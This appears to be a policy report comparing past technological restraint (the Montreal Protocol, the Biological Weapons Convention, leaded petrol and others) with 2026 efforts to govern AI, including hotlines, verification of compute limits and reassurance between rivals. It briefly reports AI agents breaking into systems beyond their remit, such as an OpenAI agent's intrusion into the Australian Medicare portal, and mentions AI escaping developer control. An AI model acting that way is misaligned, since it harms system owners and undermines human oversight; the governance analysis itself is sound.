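In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

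On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators relied mainly on Molina and Rowland's theory that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and on forecasts of future damage. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible.

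#### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont resumed its research on substitutes for CFCs in 1986 and publicly supported an international limit on CFCs that September. An environmental group had sued the American government to force it to regulate CFCs, so American producers risked national rules that their European competitors would escape, whereas an international limit would apply to all of them. DuPont was also well placed to make the substitutes, which would be more expensive than CFCs, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.

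DuPont was nevertheless slow to act on its 1975 promise. When three senators reminded the company of it in early 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The promise did not specify what measurement would trigger it, and for 13 years DuPont itself decided whether the evidence was good enough.

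#### What the Montreal Protocol required

The Montreal Protocol first froze each richer country's consumption of five CFCs at its 1986 level, then required the country to halve it by the end of the 1990s. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 in 1986 therefore consumed 80, and would have to get down to 40. Few companies made CFCs, so governments could work out these figures from company and customs records.

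Three other provisions gave countries reasons to join:

- **A threshold for starting.** The limits took effect only after 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified the protocol. No country had to cut back alone.
- **Limits on trade.** Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling CFCs to them. They also agreed to refuse refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from countries outside the agreement.
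- **Help for poorer countries.** These countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members also created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members gave countries a stronger reason to join as membership grew. Suppose a country saves $5 million a year by continuing to use CFCs but earns $20 million a year by exporting refrigerators made with them. If members buy more than a quarter of those exports, the country loses more by staying out than it saves. Each new member can raise that share, which increases the loss for countries that stay out.

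The Montreal Protocol's original cuts were too small to repair the ozone layer, but the treaty required regular scientific reviews, and a two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits without new ratifications. In 1990 members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer members moved their deadline to 1996. Every country in the United Nations has since joined. Production of the chemicals the treaty controls has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

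Members of the Montreal Protocol sometimes broke its rules. The most serious known breach was discovered because CFCs escape into the air, where anyone can sample them. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell again. An AI agreement would be harder to check this way because a secret training run releases nothing so distinctive.

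### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly every country is a member. The treaty did not provide for inspectors or require members to list their laboratories. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept such a weak arrangement because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country, as a nuclear power, had little to lose.

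The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian drug industry. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people living downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

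American officials had suspected a leak from the start, but they couldn't prove it without getting into the laboratory. The best information came from insiders, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats but could expose the secrets of drug companies and military laboratories. The first objection had some merit, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Data centres are similarly hard to inspect, because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model.

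### What countries have agreed about AI

The United States, China, France, Britain and the United Nations all started or proposed something in the autumn of 2026.

| Initiative | Who has joined | What it promises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement, September | The United States and China | Talks on risks and benefits; a channel for reporting AI incidents | A limit; a public list of incidents that require an alert |
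| Paris Call, November | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies | Outside tests "where appropriate"; ways to shut systems down; shared alerts | Deadlines; common risk limits; the United States and China |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | An agreed text; a limit; a way to detect breaches |
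| UN request, November | Nobody yet | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | An agreed text; a limit; power over unwilling countries |

#### Trump, Xi and the hotline

The American and Chinese governments had started discussing an agreement before the Hugging Face incident. In May, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying that America could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". Officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

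Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Even the two governments' short announcements differ. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls it AI.

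Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971 would be a better model. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI equivalent could list a few events that require notification, such as an agent breaking into another country's government systems.

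Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, so a hotline between them depends on domestic reporting rules, which are still weak. OpenAI documented its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal 29 days before it told Australia, and a hotline could have shortened that delay only if OpenAI had told Washington first.

Before he left for the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the US and China would share methods for testing models as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter more than the hotline, because if American and Chinese researchers ran the same test and got the same alarming result, neither government could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda.

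After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no specific military promise. It reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is broader, but it would be very hard to check from outside, and it leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they like.

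Condon reports that Trump told journalists after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

#### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron's government published the Paris Call on 9 November. Its signers acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of AI's risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, the leading French developer, promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call lacks enforcement power.

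CeSIA is right that a company can keep these promises without changing much. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signer decide when outside tests are needed. Google and Meta did not sign. The call's most useful promise is probably the one to share alerts about serious incidents, because it commits both rival companies and several governments.

#### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

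After the Paris meeting, Britain said it would take international AI norms to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact in a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact has a better chance than the Paris Call of reaching the countries that matter most. But the group works by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text.

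The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked on 23 November for a global framework for AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to get countries to meet the deadline. China favours a central role for the UN, a position its foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), but the Trump administration told the UN in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. China and the United States both have vetoes in the Security Council, so the UN can't force either of them to slow down.

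#### Whether countries need a crisis first

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that better summits will overcome these obstacles. They argue that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it could regulate its companies at home, and that smaller countries are mostly worried about losing access to the technology. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They point out that new rules on nuclear safety followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and new banking rules followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

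They want governments to draft treaties before a disaster, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and give AI safety institutes the authority to respond in an emergency. The ozone case supports this advice, because countries had already signed the Vienna Convention when Farman and his colleagues published their discovery of the hole. Countries also signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had traced a death to the ozone hole, which shows that the warning needn't be a disaster.

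### How countries could check a limit on AI

How countries verify that others are keeping an agreement depends on what the agreement limits. Countries could limit the number of chips in use, the size of training runs or the capability of the finished models. Chips are the easiest to check because inspectors can count them. Capability is the most closely related to the danger, but measuring it requires testing the other side's best models.

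| Evidence | What it can show | Does it work now? | How a country could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres, checked by satellite and power records | Where large sites are and roughly how much computing they can do | Yes, for large sites | Build small sites or disguise them |
| Chip records | How many advanced chips a country has bought | Partly | Smuggle chips or make its own |
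| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are where the owner says | Yes, if the country admits inspectors | Refuse entry or keep other chips elsewhere |
| Workload records | What the chips have been computing | Mostly still research | Falsify records or use undeclared chips |
| Tests of models | What a particular model can do | Yes, with access to the model | Hide a stronger model |
| Insiders and spies | What the other evidence misses | Yes, but unpredictably | Watch or threaten staff |

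#### Finding data centres

Two figures give a rough idea of how large a secret site would have to be. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Hidden chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 290 days | About 14 megawatts |
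| 100,000 | About 29 days | About 140 megawatts |

Satellites can spot the larger site fairly easily, since it needs rows of cooling equipment and a grid connection big enough for a small city. The smaller one could fit inside an ordinary factory. Newer chips would shrink both sites. So countries could already detect a rival's attempt to train a model far above California's threshold, but they might miss a slower project to train one that only just reached it.

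#### Counting and inspecting chips

Chip records could help inspectors find hidden data centers. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and an agreement could require them to record each chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors would then know how many chips to look for. Existing records are incomplete because buyers can resell chips through several countries. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from delays in its communications, but the software only works if the chip's owner cooperates.

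Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips is doing forbidden work, and inspectors can recognise that work, then checking n chips at random catches it with this probability:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Inspectors who check 300 chips at random from a million declared ones have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if 1% of the chips are in violation. But random checks can't detect chips that the country never declared. The Soviet Union could have opened every laboratory on an official list to inspectors and kept its weapons programme elsewhere.

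#### Finding out what the chips did

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to get better evidence than power use and network traffic can provide:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data and the code.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
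4. A computer that both sides trust reruns short parts of the training to see whether the developer's record produces the same fingerprints.
5. Chip makers' records help inspectors check that the developer has not left out any chips.

Researchers know how to do much of this checking on a small scale. Checking a frontier model is harder because thousands of chips can produce slightly different results each time they repeat the same calculation. The fingerprinting software would also have to resist a government that owned the chips and had years to tamper with them. A limit on training would not cover AI agents that do research with an existing model.

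#### The objection to letting inspectors in

Wilkinson and colleagues consider enforceable agreements politically untenable for now, in part because China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. American developers would probably object to Chinese inspectors just as strongly. Although Anthropic had invited METR, it removed evidence from METR's report so that rivals could not copy its methods.

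Shavit's approach could meet part of this objection. The trusted computer could sit in a neutral building and report only whether the records matched, without letting inspectors take anything away. Both sides would have to believe that the computer had no hidden way to leak information, which is difficult when most of the best hardware comes from one side's companies. Until engineers solve that problem, the most realistic agreement would probably limit large data centres and count their chips. Countries could start checking such an agreement with existing methods, but it would be cruder than a limit on capability, and developers could still make progress by using the same chips more efficiently.

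### How a leading country could reassure others

Inspections can show a country that its rival has kept a limit, but they don't remove the fear of what the rival will do if it wins the AI race anyway. That fear gives a government a reason to race, or even to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reduce it. The paper's concern is an adversary that expects American AI to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let the United States get its way on everything indefinitely. If the adversary thought the United States would use this advantage to threaten its survival, which the paper calls "trampling", it might risk even nuclear war to keep the United States from gaining it.

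They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. Restraint would not require the United States to slow its AI development. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a war with another great power would be terrible even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to make war less likely rather than to improve its chances of winning.

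Reassurance doesn't have to be complete to work. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample anybody. Call the adversary's probabilities for these a, b and c, where each assumes that the previous ones hold. If trampling would cost it T and a preventive war W, and the war would succeed, it has a reason to attack when:

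a × b × c × T > W

If trampling would be five times as bad as the war, the adversary has a reason to attack when a × b × c is above 20%. With a at 50%, b at 80% and c at 60%, the product is 24%. If the United States can lower c to 40%, the product falls to 16%, even though the adversary still considers trampling quite likely.

Lowering c is the hard part. A government can make a public promise and hope that others believe it would be ashamed to break it. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why this may not be enough:

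- **The power shift problem.** A reputation matters to a country that needs others' cooperation. A country with overwhelming power may not need it. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word.
- **The type shift problem.** Today's leaders may be sincere, but their successors may not share their intentions, and the same leaders may change their minds once they have the power.

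American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible to trample other countries' sovereignty. The more immediate options they examine for demonstrating restraint include writing respect for that sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, changing how officials may use AI internally, and revising the rules on war powers. More speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and systems that automatically degrade. They concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain that the United States would get the advantage and that it wanted to use it.

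The paper argues persuasively that partial reassurance has value, but its best tools also need a good deal of verification. China would have to check that the American military was using the model with the sovereignty instructions and not a copy without them. A visible slowdown could be easier to believe than a promise about future behaviour, because the United States would give up something now and delay the advantage China fears. American officials are currently sending a different signal. Trump promised in September to keep the lead over China, and Bessent said in November that American companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

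### Whether slowing down hands the lead to China

Trump objects that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, China could eventually have the most powerful AI, and with it an advantage in war, espionage and trade. Its government might also take fewer precautions or use AI to control its own people. Bessent adds that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. People who want to slow down also take the objection seriously. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and gives this as one reason to oppose a complete pause.

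American companies can slow down without falling behind China if the delay is shorter than their lead. Trump says that the United States is ahead "by a lot", which would allow a longer slowdown, but nobody knows the exact size of the lead. A six-month stop that is safe with a nine-month lead would put the United States behind if the lead were only three months. The government could begin with a short slowdown and extend it only while tests showed that the best Chinese models were still behind. It would also have to prevent the theft of American models, since a stolen model would erase the lead at once.

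Another reply is that some of the danger is shared, because an AI that escaped its developer's control would threaten people in both countries, whichever one had built it. This gives China its own reason to slow down, and Xi's call to keep AI under human control suggests that he accepts, at least in principle, that the danger is shared. The reply is weaker for dangers that depend on who owns the AI. The US government could still worry about a model that obeyed the Chinese government perfectly, and vice versa. An agreement is therefore more likely to begin with loss of control than with military power.

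Amodei would combine talks with export controls on chips to protect the American lead. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened these controls, including on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the H200, and only with a licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply, though they were "probably many years behind".

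If Bessent is right, the controls give the United States time to slow down without losing its lead. But they may also make an agreement harder to check. If they lead China to make more of its own chips, inspectors will learn less from the sales records of Nvidia and its suppliers. China may also see the controls as evidence that the United States wants to dominate it, which would make American promises of restraint harder to believe.

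The Montreal Protocol used trade limits differently, because a country could escape them by joining. Nobody has publicly offered to relax the chip controls if China accepts a verified limit on AI, so the controls slow China down but give it no reason to agree to anything. Selling China more chips in return for a promise would be risky, since the United States could not get them back if China cheated. Renting it computing power in data centres that both sides could inspect would be safer, because the owner could cut off access within hours. The restrictions of 16 November moved in the opposite direction.

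## What past changes of technological course show when compared

The ozone treaty held and the biological weapons treaty failed, but two cases can't show which of the many differences between them mattered. Several researchers have collected larger sets of technologies that people stopped, slowed or regulated. They chose their cases in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement in their findings.

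### Studies of many cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled the longest list of technologies that people delayed, declined to build or abandoned. It contains about 160 candidate cases, though Maas says many need much more investigation. Maas also gave subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would carry over to advanced AI. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's Verfassungsblog essay about the project, notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. Some cases had little to do with danger. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

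Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons nobody built get little attention. That is probably right, and the list refutes the claim that nobody ever gives up a useful technology. But the list includes only cases of restraint, so it can't show how often restraint happens.

The research group AI Impacts looked for a narrower kind of case, in which someone had a strong incentive to use a technology and held back. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three, and Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew out the lessons:

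- **Geoengineering.** Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have infected volunteers with COVID-19 on purpose and perhaps had vaccines more than a month sooner. The first such trial came after regulators had already approved several vaccines.

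Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Limits on use also slow development, because builders get less practice at making the technology cheap and safe. Regulators are cautious partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Korzekwa thinks some of this caution was a mistake, so although these cases are evidence that societies can stop a technology, they aren't evidence that societies choose the right ones to stop.

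The main weakness, which Korzekwa admits, is that nobody could have collected most of the benefits. A cooler planet is worth trillions of dollars to the world as a whole, but a company that sprayed the particles could not charge everyone who benefited. The temptation that people resisted may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and because they differ from one another. Governments had the most success when they could control physical things. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, partly because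 the material is hard to make and possible to track. The American government tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way and failed because anyone could copy it.

Vermeer also found that agreement within a profession can weaken over time. Biologists kept to their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. The work broke Chinese rules, and other researchers had known about it but did not stop it.

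The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) started from the opposite kind of case. It follows a 2001 volume that drew 12 lessons from 14 histories. The agency says most cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which people were warned of a harm and did nothing to prevent it. A collection of such cases will always make early action look wise. The agency did look for counterexamples but found none strong enough for the first volume, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. PreventionWeb reports that, for the second volume, researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that only four were clearly false alarms.

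Somebody had already called all 88 cases false alarms, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of warnings in general. A case that isn't clearly false may also be unresolved. Many mistaken warnings are dropped before they lead to any regulation, so they don't appear in a study like this one. A developer who tests every new model will see far more false alarms than a historian of regulation does.

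Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate how much protest had contributed in several cases. Each estimate is the number of percentage points by which protest raised the probability of the outcome:

| Outcome | Estimated contribution of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
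| Europe's pause on genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison's numbers are informed guesses. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, chose cases in which protest might have mattered, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The ranking of the cases is more believable than the figures. Protesters seem to have had more influence over one university's experiment than over a treaty. This is discouraging for AI, because universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested billions.

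### Leaded petrol

In 1922 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped petrol from igniting too early, which allowed more powerful cars. That October William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation that might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont, which had close ties to General Motors, whether anyone had considered the health effects. Midgley replied that nobody had done experiments but that the average street would probably have no detectable lead. Sales began in February 1923.

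The historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, used government archives to trace who controlled the evidence after that. General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes. The first agreement left the bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924, General Motors had the right to comment on drafts. Two months later, the Ethyl Corporation, a new company that General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, gained the right to approve them.

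In October 1924 five workers died and 35 fell severely ill at a New Jersey plant where 49 people processed tetraethyl lead. Some of those who died had hallucinated first. (*Ethyl lead gas history* puts the deaths there at seven, and counts at least 12 more at two other plants.) New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal experiments showed no danger to the public. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, critics at Harvard and elsewhere thought the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

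The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on lead, pointed out that lead could be controlled in a factory but not across a whole country. Most of the health officials there wanted proof of harm before they would support a ban. Ethyl suspended sales anyway, and the Surgeon General appointed seven experts to investigate.

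#### What the experts could not test

The committee had about seven months. Its doctors examined 252 men in Ohio, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923. The doctors did not know which men had been exposed. Chemists measured the lead in the men's faeces.

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
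| Garage workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

Drivers who used leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers apparently had absorbed more, but none showed symptoms of poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if suitable regulations governed its sale, and Ethyl began selling it again that year.

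This study was careful, but it examined the wrong people to answer the most important question. It included no women or children, nobody with much more than two years' exposure, and no city in which most cars burned leaded fuel. It was also small. If leaded petrol had made one in a hundred exposed men ill within two years, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that none of the 134 exposed men in the study became ill.

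*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), the experts' report published by the Public Health Service, warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease even in people whose bodies had stored only a little lead. The experts asked Congress to pay for the service to continue the research, but Congress never did. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for Ethyl, argued that the industry should pay instead, and his own study then found no evidence of a hazard.

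The pause did not last, for reasons similar to those seen in the AI pauses of 2026. Ethyl had stopped voluntarily, so it needed only a favourable report to start again. The report covered the next two years, and nobody had a duty to reopen the question later. The deaths had also drawn attention to the factories, where better handling could reduce the danger without removing any lead from petrol. Similarly, sealing off a test environment could stop the next break-in without reducing the agents' tendency to attempt one.

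According to Needleman and Gee, almost all the research for several decades came from the industry or scientists it paid. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that the agency interpreted the law as not requiring irrefutable evidence, and that few scientists would support the proposal publicly. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that car makers needed to meet new pollution limits, so there was a commercial reason to remove it.

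The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposure to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021 (UNEP, *Era of leaded petrol over*, 2021), almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

### The cases side by side

The table below starts each case at the first specific warning. A "first stop" is the earliest halt, voluntary or not, by an important actor. A "lasting rule" is one that stayed in force for years, whether or not it worked well.

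| Case and first warning | Years to first stop | Years to lasting rule | Who had to agree | Substitute | Could others see breaches? | Proposal ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1922 | 2 | About 50 in the US | One company to stop; in the end, every country | Yes, but less profitable | Yes, by testing fuel | No |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Under 1 | Under 2 | One company, then Congress and the president | Yes, other sedatives | Sales yes, trials no | Yes, Kefauver's bill |
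| Recombinant DNA, 1971 | 3 | 5 | A few laboratories, then their main funder | Partly, safer experiments | Mostly, in a small field | No |
| Ozone, 1974 | 4 | 13 | 24 countries and the European Community | Yes for sprays, later for other uses | Yes, by sampling air | Yes, a 1985 convention |
| Aviation reporting, 1974 | No stop | About 2 | Two federal agencies | Not needed | Only through reports | Partly, one airline's scheme |
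| Nuclear operators, 1977 | 1.5 | About 2 | Every American operator | Not needed | Mostly, by inspection | No |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Under 1 | 6 | 39 researchers, then one government | No close one | Only if researchers reported them | No |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Under 1, by one researcher | None yet | A few laboratories and funders | Partly, single mirror molecules | Unclear | Partly, advice to funders |
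| Biological weapons, no clear date | US stopped in 1969 | Treaty 3 years later | The US, the Soviet Union and others | Yes, nuclear weapons | No | Yes, a British draft |

First stops came fairly quickly, and those that followed a dated warning always came within four years of it. Lasting rules took from under two years to about fifty. A quick stop is therefore weak evidence about whether a lasting rule will follow.

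### Patterns, and the cases that break them

A substitute seems to help most when the company that has to give up the harmful product can profit from the replacement. Ethanol could have prevented engine knock in the 1920s, but it promised General Motors and its partners much less money than leaded petrol. DuPont defended leaded petrol in 1925 but supported limits on CFCs in 1986, and one difference was that by 1986 it expected to sell CFC substitutes. For AI, this favours proposals that let developers earn money from safer systems over proposals that only restrict them.

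When only a few people decide, a technology is easier to stop but equally easy to restart, as Ethyl did with leaded gasoline. The Montreal Protocol needed many more signatures and took much longer, but no single company or government could cancel it. A pause by one frontier AI developer is closer to the Ethyl case, because that developer could end it alone.

Being able to detect a practice easily helps people enforce an existing rule against it, as when scientists traced illegal CFC emissions to eastern China, but does much less to bring about a new rule. American law allowed lead in petrol for half a century, even though any chemist could detect it.

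A ready proposal shortened the delay after thalidomide, and existing institutions can have the same effect. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, countries had agreed on two conventions about nuclear emergencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Fallout had also crossed many borders, and nobody could seriously dispute its source. The Three Mile Island accident seven years earlier had produced no treaty, partly because the harm stayed in the United States. But the Fukushima accident of 2011 led only to a non-binding action plan, even though it had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency was there to respond. Preparation evidently isn't enough when governments don't want new obligations.

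Deaths do not determine whether or how quickly governments act. Leaded petrol went back on sale after workers making its lead additive died in 1924. Countries limited CFCs without waiting for deaths. COVID-19 killed millions, but governments argued about its origin, and a pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States.

Who had the burden of proof may explain more about these cases than any column in the table. Merrell had to show that thalidomide was safe, so gaps in its evidence kept the drug off the American market. Leaded petrol went back on sale because its critics had to show that it was harmful, and the evidence had gaps. Geoengineering complicates this pattern. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but Korzekwa points out that the evidence is missing because they have opposed the research.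 A developer who had to prove a model safe before training it could also be unable to gather the evidence, whereas one who had to prove it safe before releasing it, or before using it to build a successor, would have a model to test.

Nine cases are too few to decide among these explanations. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether a substitute existed, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example.

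### Missing cases and unknown alternatives

A larger table would not help much if it contained only cases people remember. Suppose that 20 technologies changed course after a warning and 200 did not, and that 80% of each group had a substitute. Technologies with a substitute then changed course at the same 9% rate as those without one (16 of 176 and 4 of 44), so having a substitute made no difference. Someone who looked only at the 20 that changed course would see that 16 had a substitute and could wrongly conclude that substitutes helped.

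All the comparative studies have some version of this selection problem. Maas and AI Impacts collect cases of restraint, the European Environment Agency mostly collects warnings that were ignored, and Vermeer collects analogies that were already popular. The nine cases above have it too, because historians rarely write about warnings that everyone forgot. A better study would begin with a list of warnings made in a given period, before anyone knew how they turned out, and follow all of them.

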